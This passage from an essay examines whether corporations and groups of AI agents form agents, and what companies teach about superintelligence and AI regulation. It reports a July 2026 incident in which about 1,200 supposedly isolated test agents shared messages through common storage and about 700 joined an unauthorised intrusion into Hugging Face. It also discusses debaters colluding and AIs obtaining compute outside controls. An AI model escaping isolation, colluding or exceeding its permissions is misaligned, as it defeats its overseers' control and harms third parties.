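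The panel's statements can also differ from anybody's best estimate. In 2007 it projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but it left out any future acceleration in ice flow because there was too little published research to support a number. An expert who thought that faster ice flow would add something could still endorse the range for the limited purpose of projecting the rise without it. "Acceptance" describes this well. But the panel revises its reports as the evidence changes, so over successive assessments it also shows some of the responsiveness that we expect of a believer.

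A scientific field has no goals or beliefs of its own. Climate scientists correct one another's errors, and this pattern persists as people retire and new ones arrive. The aims of individual scientists, who each want to understand something or get credit for it, explain the pattern, just as individual aims explain how a city stays supplied with bread. What we call the field's view is only an aggregate of its members' attitudes.

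Fields still produce knowledge, sometimes without anyone noticing. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson compared two sets of medical papers that rarely cited each other. One set reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and the other that blood tends to be unusually viscous in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white in the cold. Swanson combined these findings and suggested that fish oil might help these patients. Anyone could have worked this out in a library, but until then medicine did not believe it, just as the carmaker did not believe that its cars were dangerous.

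## Whether corporations are a guide to artificial superintelligence

A corporation has goals, unlike a scientific field, which can produce knowledge without having any. It can also do things no single person could, such as design an airliner. Some writers therefore think people have lived with something like artificial superintelligence for centuries and can learn from the experience. Whether they are right depends on which features have made corporations as dangerous or as manageable as they are, and on whether AI systems will share those features.

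### Corporations as artificial agents

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers uses a standard AI textbook's definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. He argues that a company meets this definition, and that it is intelligent because it makes plans and solves problems to reach its goals. It keeps some of its knowledge in databases and memos, but most of it in its employees' minds and skills. Some of its reasoning consists of fixed business processes. In other cases, one employee makes a decision, and suitable colleagues check it against the company's goals before anyone acts.

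Kuipers's best example of a company distinct from its leaders is Apple, which removed its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. He argues that this could not have happened if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. He grants that we could also describe it as a political fight among Apple's senior managers, but he thinks companies make decisions through such fights, much as competing signals in a brain determine which neuron fires. The example shows that Apple was not Jobs's instrument, but it might still have been the instrument of the managers who won the fight.

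Kuipers also thinks that companies have a drive to survive. Those that fail to protect their wealth go bankrupt or fall to a competitor, so the ones we see around us tend to be good at protecting it. A robot may have no such drive, because it comes from a designer rather than from selection. (Selection could also act on companies run by AI, which the next section discusses.)

The science fiction writer Charles Stross (2018), in *Dude, you broke the future!*, calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He compares them to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which ends up turning all the metal in the solar system into them. He argues that companies make different things but all need revenue to survive, so they pursue it whatever their official purpose is, sometimes by changing the rules they operate under instead of selling more. According to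 Boing Boing (2017), the writers Ted Chiang and Cory Doctorow also see companies as slow AIs, and suspect that technology billionaires who fear runaway machines are really thinking of their own businesses.

Stross concedes that a real company is less single-minded than a paperclip maximiser, because it also aims to expand and has to accommodate whoever is in charge. Companies don't seem especially good at surviving either. He reports that the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, fell from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20.

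Kuipers and Stross used ideas about AI to explain what is wrong with companies, not to forecast superintelligence. Kuipers thought the risk of a robot takeover was very small, and Stross saw little evidence that humanlike AI was coming soon. Drawing conclusions about AI from companies requires a further argument.

List makes the comparison most precisely. Because he defines beliefs and goals by their function, he can treat a group agent as a special case of AI whose "hardware" is social rather than electronic. If he is right, we can ask the same questions about group agents and AI systems, such as whether they can bear responsibility and what a regulator should require before licensing them. But things of the same kind can differ greatly in how much damage they can do, and List's classification leaves open how capable an AI system might be and how hard it would be to stop.

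### Speed, numbers and quality of thought

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence, as the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* summarises it, consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are.

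Companies come closest to the collective form of superintelligence. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, gives the examples of designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once. But no existing company meets Bostrom's definition, which requires abilities far beyond those of existing groups. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) similarly reserves "artificial superintelligence" for a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Corporations are not superintelligences by these definitions, though they may fit parts of the description.

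Suppose a carmaker has a million written complaints and wants to find every one that mentions the brakes. If each takes three minutes to read, one employee working 2,000 hours a year would need 25 years. A thousand employees could finish in 50 hours, plus some time to combine their lists.

Suppose the same thousand people have to work out by hand where a comet will be next year. The calculation has a thousand steps of three minutes each, and each step starts from the position the previous one produced. One person would need 50 hours, and a thousand would need about as long, because only one of them can work at a time. Hiring more people would not help, but a single worker who thought a hundred times faster would finish in half an hour.

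Most work lies between these extremes. If a share s of a job has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly, then n people need

T(n) = T(1) × (s + (1 − s)/n),

where T(1) is the time one person needs. Even if only a tenth of the job is sequential, a thousand people finish it less than ten times as fast as one person does. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and it is generous to companies because it ignores the time people spend in meetings.

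Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, uses this contrast to argue that companies are superhuman only in some ways. They can do an enormous amount of work in a month, but they are slow to react, because a system can't respond faster than its slowest necessary part. They also have a wider range of expertise than any individual. A rocket company can hire specialists in engines, aerodynamics and electronics, who together design a better rocket than any of them could alone. But on each subject the company is only about as good as its best specialist.

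Many problems don't divide into subjects, because they need one good idea. A company can ask everyone for a suggestion and pick the best. Miles models this by assuming that the quality of a person's idea follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. With those numbers, the best of ten ideas averages about 131, the best of a hundred about 150, and the best of a thousand about 165. Each tenfold increase in staff therefore adds less than the one before. (Miles quotes smaller gains, about 25 points for a hundred people and 35 for a thousand, which would fit a standard deviation of 10 or 11. The curve flattens in the same way.)

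Even this overstates what real companies can do. Colleagues with similar training tend to have similar ideas, so a thousand suggestions from them are worth less than a thousand independent ones. Somebody also has to recognise the best idea. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to human experts but turned out to be pivotal. If a junior employee of a Go-playing company had proposed it, the senior players would probably have rejected it. A large group can also lose to one expert, as when Garry Kasparov won a chess game over the internet against a large crowd that chose its moves together.

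The contrast between numbers and quality is less sharp than it looks. AISafety.info doubts that ten thousand average physicists could have invented general relativity, but Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein couldn't have done so either if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food. Organisation gives talented people time, tools and earlier results to build on, and over generations this has produced ideas that no isolated genius would have reached. Miles is right about what a company can do with a problem this year. It is harder to say whether a much better organised group could do far more over decades, and his model doesn't address that.

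### What a regulator could learn from companies

How dangerous an AI system would be depends on more than its intelligence. Regulators have long experience controlling companies, and some of it applies to AI better than the rest.

Speed is the clearest case, and an alarming one, because institutions that already fall behind companies will fall further behind a superintelligence that thinks faster. Companies are relatively easy to control partly because they react slowly, yet the law often fails to keep up with them. Stross gives two examples. The European rule on cookie notices arrived in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track their visitors, and the European court ruling that Uber was a taxi service came eight years after Uber was founded.

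Genewein and colleagues note that an AI system can be duplicated along with everything it has learned, then paused or restored at will. Businesses cannot really copy themselves in this way. A coffee chain that opens its hundredth shop has to find and train new people, who will run the shop a little differently, so the growth of coffee chains is no guide to how such a system would spread. Kuipers mentions a related problem that should worry regulators. Companies can split, merge, own one another and set up dummy firms to hide who is responsible, so it is already difficult to work out whom to hold accountable.

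A company also needs people for nearly everything it does, and people can refuse, resign or call a journalist. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, notes that even tobacco companies consist of humans who might object to being turned into paperclips. This protection is far from complete, since tobacco employees put up with a great deal, but it is a reason for reassurance about companies. It does not apply to AI systems that can run without staff. List points out that people make up a group agent, whereas an AI system's designers only cause it to exist. Its attitudes could later change without any change in the people who built it.

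Disagreement inside companies offers some protection too. Arbital observes that an executive may forgo company profit for fear of personal liability, and that there are limits to what employees will do to keep the company in business. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, most of the gains would go to people other than those who risked prison. *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (O'Reilly 2023) describes how these interests converge when boards pay executives in stock options, so that the people who are supposed to restrain the company get rich from the thing it maximises. This is alarming if the parts of an AI system turn out to share a single goal, because none of them would have a private reason to hold back.

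It is harder to judge whether companies or AI systems are more transparent. Investigators can read a company's emails and question its staff in a language they understand. Developers have an AI system's complete code and can rerun it from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a company's decisions, but they may not understand why it did what it did. O'Reilly wants governments to register powerful models and require regular disclosures and audits, as they do for public companies. Financial auditing is mildly reassuring, since it shows that outsiders can check organisations far larger than themselves. But auditors examine records that people wrote for other people, so their success is weak evidence that anyone could audit a system whose reasoning isn't in human language.

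Regulation of corporations has had mixed results. Stross credits it with making cars much safer than in the 1950s, when seat belts weren't standard. So governments have changed what powerful profit-seeking organisations do without abolishing them, which is reassuring. But companies also help to write the rules. O'Reilly recalls that Purdue Pharma successfully lobbied regulators to limit planned warnings about its opioid OxyContin. Stross adds that agencies often recruit from the industries they oversee, because few other people understand the technology. That problem could easily be worse with AI. Punishment may also work less well, since a chief executive fears prison, while an AI system has reason to avoid a fine only if the fine interferes with its goals.

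### Surviving companies and surviving superintelligence

Some people find the comparison comforting. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, for instance, describes corporations as sociopaths that have done great damage but also great good. If people have prospered alongside corporations for centuries, perhaps they can prosper alongside superintelligent machines too.

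Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, develops this thought into a more careful objection by taking a standard argument for expecting catastrophe from AI and replacing the AI systems with corporations. Companies are likely to pursue goals. It is hard to give them goals that fully match what people want, and a company told only to maximise revenue might do well for a while before it harmed society. Companies are also more capable than individuals, so we should expect them to gradually take control of the future. Yet people don't generally regard companies as a threat to human survival, so the original argument must be missing something.

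Grace considers the obvious replies that companies are made of humans, aren't smart enough and aren't coherent enough. She seems right to answer that anyone who relies on these differences should put them into the argument. Her substitution shows that we can't infer "disaster" from "powerful, with somewhat wrong goals" without saying how powerful the system is and how far it can act without human cooperation. It doesn't show that superintelligence would be safe, and Grace herself thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern.

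The history of companies can't show that whatever kept them in check will also work on AI. As far as we can tell, companies have been manageable because they are slow, divided, dependent on their employees and surrounded by rivals of similar ability. A superintelligent system might have none of these limits. Experience with companies is evidence about companies, and perhaps about similar systems, but it is not much evidence about a system without those limits.

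O'Reilly draws the opposite lesson, arguing that companies are already paperclip maximisers. Oil companies deny climate change, drug companies peddle opioids and internet companies build addictive products because their overriding command is to increase shareholder value. If we can't align companies with human interests, we should expect trouble with something more powerful.

These cases show that an organisation can do serious harm by pursuing a narrow target, even when humans hold every position of authority in it. They are weaker evidence that AI will do the same. Some of the harm comes from human greed, and an AI system may or may not have anything similar. Some of it comes from a mistaken idea of what the law demands. Kuipers points out that American courts let directors consider employees, customers and the environment, as long as they can justify this by the shareholders' long-term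 interests. The opioid epidemic is terrible, but it doesn't indicate how likely human extinction is, because it didn't require or reveal the abilities that would make extinction possible.

O'Reilly has a better argument, which doesn't depend on companies and AI being alike. Companies build, own and manage AI systems, so those systems will tend to inherit the companies' objectives. A firm that makes money from attention, for example, will probably train its models to hold attention. A company's past conduct is therefore directly relevant to how its AI systems may behave.

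### Firms staffed by AI

Most limits on companies are limits of their human employees. A company that replaced its employees with AI agents could avoid these limits while keeping its procedures, assets and goals. Genewein and colleagues consider this one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. They draw on List and Pettit to suggest that many AI agents could form group agents, "such as fully automated corporations", with representations and goals distinct from those of their members. No single agent in such a company would need to be smarter than a person.

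Human organisations need layers of managers because one person can talk to only so many others. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive might almost literally talk to every employee. It could also staff a new department in hours by copying an agent that already knew the job. If the company's many workers also thought a hundred times faster than people, it could finish the comet calculation as quickly as one fast worker and the complaints in half an hour.

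A large group of AI copies might still lack high-quality ideas. Suppose a thousand copies of one model each suggest an idea. Because they share their training, their ideas will tend to be good or bad together. If three-quarters of the variance in quality is shared, the expected gain from picking the best of a thousand ideas falls by half, from about 65 points to about 32. Genewein and colleagues accept that human groups benefit from diversity but leave open whether copies of one model can too.

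A company made up of copies of one AI may be better described as one agent working in many places than as a group, if the copies all make the same judgments. List and Pettit's paradoxes arise because members disagree. If every copy makes the same consistent judgments, majority votes are consistent too, and the company never has to believe anything that its members don't. A company of specialised agents that see different data and reach different conclusions fits List and Pettit's theory much better, and it would also have to solve the coordination problems that human companies face.

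Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, offer an economic model of those problems. They separate competence, meaning how good agents are at tasks, from coordination, meaning how well they work together. In their introductory example, a company of m workers produces this much per worker:

L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(y−1).

Here L is the team's competence, and y measures its average ability to coordinate. The middle factor represents the gains from dividing up work, which are large at first and then level off; they set φ at 1.75. The last factor represents the balance between building on colleagues' work and losing time to them. As long as y is below 1, output per worker peaks when the company has

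m* = φ/(1 − y) − 1

workers and then declines. With y at 0.75, the value they give to ordinary human specialists, the best size is six. At 0.9 it is between sixteen and seventeen, and at 0.99 it is 174. Once y reaches 1 there is no best size, because adding workers always raises output per worker.

Competence doesn't appear in the formula for m*, so smarter AI workers would make each company more productive but not bigger. Only better coordination would remove the limit on company size. In a large enough market, the model then predicts a sudden shift towards one giant AI company. Imas and colleagues give reasons to think AI might coordinate that well. People have limited attention, lose information whenever they hand over work, and have their own careers to consider, while copies of one model could pass on their complete working state and pursue a common objective.

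The model also shows why better individual minds may not be enough to outperform a company. A worker who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of only 1.8 alone, because a low score in either skill greatly reduces L. A team with equal numbers of such coders and of writers with the reverse scores has a competence of 5. An AI agent that scored 3 at both skills would have a competence of 3, which is higher than any of these workers' but lower than their company's.

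Imas and colleagues admit that the formula is somewhat ad hoc, and they describe its results as scenarios rather than forecasts. The threshold at 1 follows from the form they chose. A different formula would probably still support the broader point that AI firms will stay small, or stay dependent on human managers, until AI agents get better at working together.

AI agents are not yet very good at coordinating. Imas and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which systems of several AI agents failed on 41 to 87% of tasks because the agents misunderstood one another, lost information or didn't check results properly. In another 2025 study, adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70%. Models have improved a great deal since, but coordination remains hard. OpenAI can now put thousands of agents on one mathematical problem, as it did with the fluid equations. Yet its researcher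 Noam Brown said in September 2026 that less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs came from coordination among agents rather than from single agents working for longer. In training, agents easily settle into working separately.

An incident in July 2026 suggests that a group of AIs can be dangerous even when it is poorly coordinated. During a test of cybersecurity skills, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated discovered a storage area they could all reach. They posted some 70,000 messages there and convinced one another of false beliefs about how the testers would grade them. About 700 of them then took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had organised the agents, and they had no charter or chief executive. But they shared a goal for a while, and the kind of protection that comes from disagreement among a corporation's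 employees mostly failed.

Fully automated corporations of any size are still hypothetical. Imas and colleagues write that AI has so far made startups leaner and hierarchies flatter, with no large change in employment or market structure. Demand for experienced managers is steady or rising, as we would expect if AI agents can do many tasks but need people to direct them.

Companies in which humans direct a mostly artificial workforce are therefore likely to come first, and the history of corporations is a more useful guide to them than to a lone superintelligence. Such a company would still have a legal address, assets a court could seize and directors who feared prison, but it would have fewer employees who might refuse an order or warn the public. Its directors could easily know as little about their agents' work as the owners of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* knew about its bow doors,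 and would have less time to find out.

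## When tools and human selectors together form an agent

Each AI worker in an automated company would have goals, even if they differed from the company's. Many organisations instead use AI as a tool. A battery maker, for example, might have a program that proposes recipes for new materials and chemists who decide which to try. The chemists are selectors, people who choose which of the tool's outputs to keep, fund or develop. The company may be trying to make the cheapest battery in the world even though the program has no goals and the chemists only want interesting work. It isn't obvious how an organisation can pursue a goal that none of its parts pursues.

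Tools and human selectors could together form an agent, since a system can have a goal that none of its parts has. No wheel or circuit in Pettit's table-top robot has the goal of keeping the bottles upright, yet the robot rights them. But most collections of parts have no goal as a whole, and adding people who pick among a tool's outputs doesn't automatically create one.

### Services in place of an agent

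Much early writing about superintelligence imagined a single agent that rebuilds itself to become smarter. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed a large collection of AI services instead, each of which would do a bounded task and then stop. A translation service, for example, might contain more knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology than any person has, but would use it only to translate. Other services would design, test and update services, so the collection could eventually do whatever a superintelligent agent could, without anyone having to build one.

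Drexler expects that improving a service will usually narrow what it can do. A race car is faster than a bus but can't carry a busload of passengers. Likewise, if developers penalise a translation program for wasted computation, training will tend to remove any ability to plan journeys.

He gives several reasons why the collection need not be one big agent. There is no standard way to add up the goals of several agents, and rational agents who interact can produce results that none of them would have chosen. Developers can set services against each other, so that one proposes a plan and another criticises it. A user can consult one service and then its competitor, which would make no sense if the two were a single agent. And a service that works as a fixed function can't negotiate with others or adjust to their purposes.

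The point about consulting competitors is weak, because a carmaker may be an agent even though its customers can play its sales department off against its repair shop. The point about adding up goals shows only that a collection of services need not be an agent. Some collections may still be agents, as Drexler accepts. He warns that connected services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, since powerful agents evolved from simpler systems, and that people might deliberately build systems to maximise money. As Jørgensen and colleagues note, his proposal is safer than a single superintelligent agent only if someone prevents unwanted collective agents from forming.

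The argument from fixed functions is more promising, but it depends on what "fixed" means. A language model's network normally stays the same while people use it, yet the model responds differently to different messages. If services can leave messages for one another, they can negotiate without any change to their networks. The 1,200 AI agents that found a shared storage area in July 2026 influenced one another this way. A developer who wants services to stay separate therefore has to control what each one can read and remember, and Drexler recommends such controls.

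He also expected that general-purpose agents would offer little that services could not. Developers have built such agents anyway and now run them in teams of thousands. This counts against his forecast, but not against his claim that a collection of bounded services can be very capable without being an agent.

### An actor and a critic

Programmers sometimes build a learning system from two parts with different aims. An actor chooses what to do, and a critic predicts how much reward each choice will bring. The actor looks only for the highest prediction, and the critic only tries to make its predictions accurate. Neither part seeks the reward itself, but the system as a whole seems to, and Jørgensen and colleagues explain why.

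Suppose the actor must choose between two recipes for a battery material. Recipe A produces crystals 30% of the time and recipe B 80% of the time. A battery with crystals works 90% of the time, and one without them works 20% of the time. The chances of a working battery are therefore

A: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41,

B: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

An accurate critic predicts these numbers, so the actor chooses B. Suppose the laboratory then changes to an electrolyte that crystals spoil, so that batteries work 20% of the time with crystals and 90% without them. The critic's predictions become 0.69 for A and 0.34 for B, and the actor switches to A. A single agent that wanted working batteries and knew the odds would have made the same two choices.

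Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the match holds whatever the probabilities are, so in their framework a model with one reward-seeking agent is a valid summary of the two-part model. Kenton and colleagues had suggested the one-agent description earlier but did not justify it.

The standard analysis of each part alone suggests that neither has an incentive to affect whether crystals form, because the actor's objective concerns a prediction and the critic's concerns its own error. Yet together they produce crystals when crystals help and avoid them when they don't. Someone who inspected each part only separately would therefore miss the only goal that matters to the laboratory.

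The pair also comes close to meeting List and Pettit's three conditions. The critic's predictions represent how things are, the actor's choices change the world, and the two are connected so that together they aim for working batteries. But the proof assumes that the critic's predictions stay accurate as conditions change. If the critic had stopped learning before the electrolyte changed, the actor would have gone on choosing B, and only 34% of the batteries would have worked. The proof also describes the two parts once they have settled, and it doesn't guarantee that parts still learning will ever settle.

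A chemist could replace the critic, rating recipes while the program learns to propose whatever she rates highly. If she checks her ratings against later tests and corrects them, the pair will act as though it wanted working batteries, even if she only cares about being right. If she rates recipes by how elegant she finds them, the pair will aim at elegance, and the batteries will work only if elegant recipes happen to be good ones. The program might even find recipes that impress her but fail in the laboratory. Drexler points to a similar problem in existing systems that optimise messages for appeal, regardless of truth.

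The human selector often has a bigger role than the critic. If the program only lists twenty recipes and the chemist picks one, she both judges and chooses. The pair's goal is then her goal, and she is using the program as a tool. A collective goal becomes a serious possibility when no single selector's aims explain what the system does, either because the work is divided as it is between actor and critic, or because many people choose under a common procedure.

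### Parts that never adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a theorem about when a collective agent cannot form. It concerns parts that follow a fixed rule, as a thermostat does even if someone rewires its heater to cool the room. In simplified form, the theorem makes three assumptions:

- The model of the group is a valid summary of the model of its parts, and for every situation in the group model, some change to the parts would bring it about.
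- The translation between the models keeps every distinction among the inputs to the group's decision.
- Each part that contributes to the group's decision follows a fixed rule, whatever happens in the rest of the system.

It follows that the group is not a non-trivial agent, meaning one that responds differently to the same inputs in at least two situations.

To see why, take any two situations in the group model. We can bring about both by changing things outside the deciding parts. Those parts have fixed rules, so they turn inputs into outputs in the same way in both situations. The translation keeps different inputs distinct, so the group also turns inputs into outputs in the same way in both. Since this is true of any two situations, the group never changes its policy.

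The assumption about the translation is easy to overlook. Suppose a screening program rejects every grant proposal longer than ten pages, but an observer's model records only whether each proposal is in physics or biology. If biologists start writing longer proposals, the observer would think an agent had changed its policy to disfavor biology, when in fact the program is the same and the model omits proposal length.

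A person who always applied the same checklist in the same way, regardless of the results, would count as a fixed part and could not form a non-trivial agent with a fixed tool. Real selectors learn, get bored and copy one another, so the theorem usually doesn't apply to them. But they don't necessarily form an agent, just as a traffic jam has no goal even though its drivers all adapt to circumstances.

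The theorem also rules out less than it may seem to, because List and Pettit can count a system with one fixed policy as an agent. The table-top robot's program may never change, and the robot might roll away from every bottle if someone reversed its motors. It is still an agent by their definition because its single rule copes with bottles in many positions. A developer could cite the theorem to say that a set of tools won't find new methods when its old ones stop working, but the tools could still pursue a target by a fixed and very elaborate rule.

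That limited assurance could be valuable. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. The method could fail if the debaters worked together towards some other goal. A proof that they can't form a collective agent would help, but debaters who respond to each other's arguments may be hard to describe as fixed parts.

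### Picbreeder

Adaptive selectors can be very productive without sharing a goal. The computer scientist Kenneth Stanley and his colleagues launched the website Picbreeder in the late 2000s. It showed visitors pictures generated by a program, and each visitor picked the ones they liked. The program then made slightly altered copies of these, and the visitor chose again. Visitors could publish a picture at any point, and others could breed it further.

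People used Picbreeder to breed pictures of butterflies, skulls and faces from simple blobs. Stanley found a picture of a car while breeding descendants of an alien's face, when the eyes moved down and began to look like wheels. Neither he nor the visitor who had published the face was trying to make a car. Later, he and Brian Woolley had the same kind of program try to reproduce individual Picbreeder images by selecting whatever looked most like them. The program usually failed, because the ancestors of a good picture often look nothing like it.

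The visitors' own tastes explain what Picbreeder produced, just as private aims explain how a city gets its bread. If every visitor had lost interest in cars, nothing about the site would have led anyone to breed more of them. The claim that Picbreeder as a whole wanted to make pictures that people like lets us predict only that people will keep the pictures they like, which we already knew. Picbreeder had a kind of memory, since published pictures stayed available, but the pictures served as material for further breeding and did not represent how things are.

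### A research fund in four stages

An organisation built from similar parts can acquire a goal gradually. In an invented example, the founder of a charity called the Battery Fund has died and left it money but no instructions beyond its subject. Each year a language model writes 1,000 research proposals. Twenty reviewers each read fifty and pick five, and the fund pays laboratories to carry out the hundred chosen proposals.

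The second column of the table shows how many of the hundred projects would change if we replaced ten of the twenty reviewers and repeated the year with the same proposals. This indicates how far these choices depend on particular people. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Stage | Projects that change | List and Pettit's conditions | Pettit's later test | Predictive view | Individualist view |
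|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reviewers choose by taste | 45 | no group beliefs or goals | neither; nobody speaks for the fund | neither; no stable pattern to predict | only people choosing |
| 2. They use written criteria and keep records | 20 | beliefs, but a weak goal | neither yet; the fund can't commit itself | both, but as rough predictions | only people sharing notes |
| 3. The fund replaces those who depart from the criteria | 5 | beliefs and a goal | both, if it has a voice | both, if its choices adapt | only people enforcing rules |
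| 4. It spends income to secure its future | 5 | both, in more situations | both, with more to lose | both, with a wider range of predictions | only people managing money |

If the reviewers' tastes are unrelated, a new reviewer has a one-in-ten chance of keeping each of the previous reviewer's choices. On average, each new reviewer changes 4.5 of the five choices, so ten new reviewers change 45 projects. The fund's choices depend on who happens to read which proposals, much as policy in the random dictator countries depended on whom the lottery picked. The reviewers know a good deal about batteries, but what one of them learns doesn't reach the others.

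A low figure at this stage would not prove that the fund had a goal. If every reviewer, old or new, came from one university department that strongly favored sodium batteries, replacing half of them would change very little. The fund's apparent preference would only reflect the reviewers' tastes, and it would disappear if the next reviewers came from somewhere else.

**Criteria and records.** The reviewers now vote to prefer batteries that are cheap and survive many charges, and they record how each funded project turned out. Suppose each new reviewer keeps three of a predecessor's five choices, so that twenty projects change. A record that a certain compound cracks can now guide a reviewer who has never met the chemist who discovered this. On List's definition, the record functions as a belief. The criteria function as a goal only as far as reviewers follow them, and a reviewer who prefers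 elegant chemistry can ignore them. The fund therefore can't promise a laboratory that next year's reviewers will follow the criteria, even if it publishes them.

If the model's developers also train it on the reviewers' scores, the fund starts to resemble the actor and the critic. The model learns to write proposals that score well, while the reviewers correct their scores as results come in. The fund may then push towards better batteries even if its reviewers take more pride in accurate forecasts than in batteries.

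**Enforcement.** The reviewers elect a committee that compares everyone's choices with the criteria and replaces reviewers who don't follow them. Only five projects now change. List and Pettit's conditions clearly hold, because the records represent what works, the criteria set the target, and the committee keeps the funding consistent with both, whoever the reviewers are. If the committee also speaks for the fund, it can promise a laboratory three years of support and make sure later reviewers keep that promise.

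But strict enforcement can stop the fund from adapting. Suppose the criteria say "fund sodium compounds", and the committee replaces anyone who reads them differently. The figure might fall to zero, but the reviewers would become fixed parts. If sodium grew scarce and expensive, the fund would keep paying for sodium research. If the language model never changed either, the fund could not be a non-trivial agent, by the theorem on fixed parts. The fund is more likely to adapt if the criteria name a result, such as the lowest cost per charge, and the committee revises its methods as evidence arrives.

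To test whether the fund is an agent, we therefore need to vary its circumstances as well as its reviewers. An agent's choices should stay much the same when reviewers leave, which Pettit calls internal robustness, and should shift when the old methods stop serving the goal. Even then, an observer has to decide whether the records are an input to the fund's policy or part of it. If they are an input, the fund may seem to follow one fixed rule for turning records into grants, but if they are part of the policy, the policy changes whenever someone adds a result.

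**Securing the future.** The funded inventions begin to earn licence fees. The committee puts part of the income into a reserve, hires lawyers and signs a contract with a second AI supplier in case the first one fails. The figure stays at five, because none of this affects how reviewers choose proposals. These safeguards are not what makes the fund an agent, since the table-top robot is an agent and has no savings. But the fund would now keep pursuing its goal if it were sued or lost a supplier, and an observer could use that goal to predict what the committee will buy as well as which projects it will support.

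An individualist could instead explain the reserve by saying that committee members want to keep their salaries. We could check whether they would still build up the reserve if they were unpaid, or whether they would give the money to another charity that did the same research more cheaply. If the reserve grew only when their pay depended on it, their private aims would explain it. Otherwise, the individualist could still describe everything the fund does in terms of people in roles, as Ludwig does, but the description would have to include a lasting aim that those roles serve. The next section discusses whether the fund would also resist being closed.

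### Competition among AI-run corporations

The Battery Fund's committee decided to secure its future, but competition might also produce organisations that look after themselves without anyone planning it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue this way about the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal form they propose in which humans would own the corporation and AIs would run it.

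Arbel and colleagues start from the problem that AI agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear, so a court may be unable to tell which one caused an accident. Tracing the act to a human owner would help, but owners can't watch everything their agents do. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to be able to deter the AIs directly, which requires lasting entities with coherent goals that the law can penalize.

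An A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Any AI that held the company's main digital key could act for the company and give other AIs narrower permissions, such as permission to spend up to $100. An act would belong to the company if it carried the company's digital signature. Peter French's recognition rules served a similar purpose for ordinary corporations, but a computer could check a digital signature in milliseconds. The company could never plead that a rogue AI had exceeded its authority, because the law would not recognise any smaller AI agent within the company.

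Arbel and colleagues argue that these companies would come to have coherent goals even if nobody inspected their AIs. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost anything, so the one that holds the main key has a strong reason to share full control only with AIs that have the same goals. It will sometimes misjudge another AI's goals. If two AIs with different goals both gain full control, each has a reason to spend the company's money before the other does, and the money soon runs out. The companies that survive competition are therefore the ones whose controlling AIs have the same goals.

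The companies would then respond to liability as other firms do. A court that orders an A-corp to pay damages takes away resources that its AIs need, so the AIs have a reason to prevent harm even if they don't care about the law. The A-corp's human owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. Courts could make them pay more if they had ordered the wrongdoing, given the company too little money or used it to hide a fraud.

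The argument depends on incoherent companies failing quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people register 900 A-corps a month, and that the 300 incoherent ones last six months on average while the others last five years. In the long run there would be 1,800 incoherent companies and 36,000 coherent ones, so about one in twenty would be incoherent. If subsidies or patient investors kept the incoherent ones going for two years, the share would rise to one in six. Competition can reduce the number of incoherent companies, but it can't eliminate them while people keep founding new ones.

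A coherent goal can also be a harmful one. Suppose a fraud would bring in $50,000, and there is a one-in-five chance that a court will discover it and take everything the company owns. For a company with $10,000 of its own, the average result of committing the fraud is

0.8 × $50,000 − 0.2 × $10,000 = a gain of $38,000.

The fraud becomes unprofitable only when the company has at least $200,000 of its own to lose. The A-corp scheme would therefore rely heavily on a rule that these companies hold enough capital. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for owners as a starting point, but would abandon it if experience shows that owners should pay more.

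Arbel and colleagues also assume that AIs can't easily get computing power outside the system. An AI that could steal it, or buy it from a seller who asked no questions, would have less to fear from losing its company. They concede that voluntary adoption won't be enough, because some customers prefer anonymity and a pedestrian can't choose which AI-driven vehicle hits her. They think the law should eventually require AIs that act in public to do so through registered A-corps, and should require businesses to check their credentials.

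The human owners are selectors too. In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues admit that an owner who dislikes an AI's goals might take out all the money and close the company, though an owner might also let the AIs spend some of it as they like if the company is doing well. The companies that survive would then be those that satisfy their owners as well as their customers. An owner who reads only the quarterly profits is like the chemist who rates recipes without testing them, and may keep a company going because its reports look good.

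Even where selection works, it may favour useful habits over flexible pursuit of a goal. A company that always keeps a large cash reserve might survive three recessions without its AIs ever considering what the reserve is for. We would learn more by watching what the company did when holding cash became a mistake, such as during rapid inflation.

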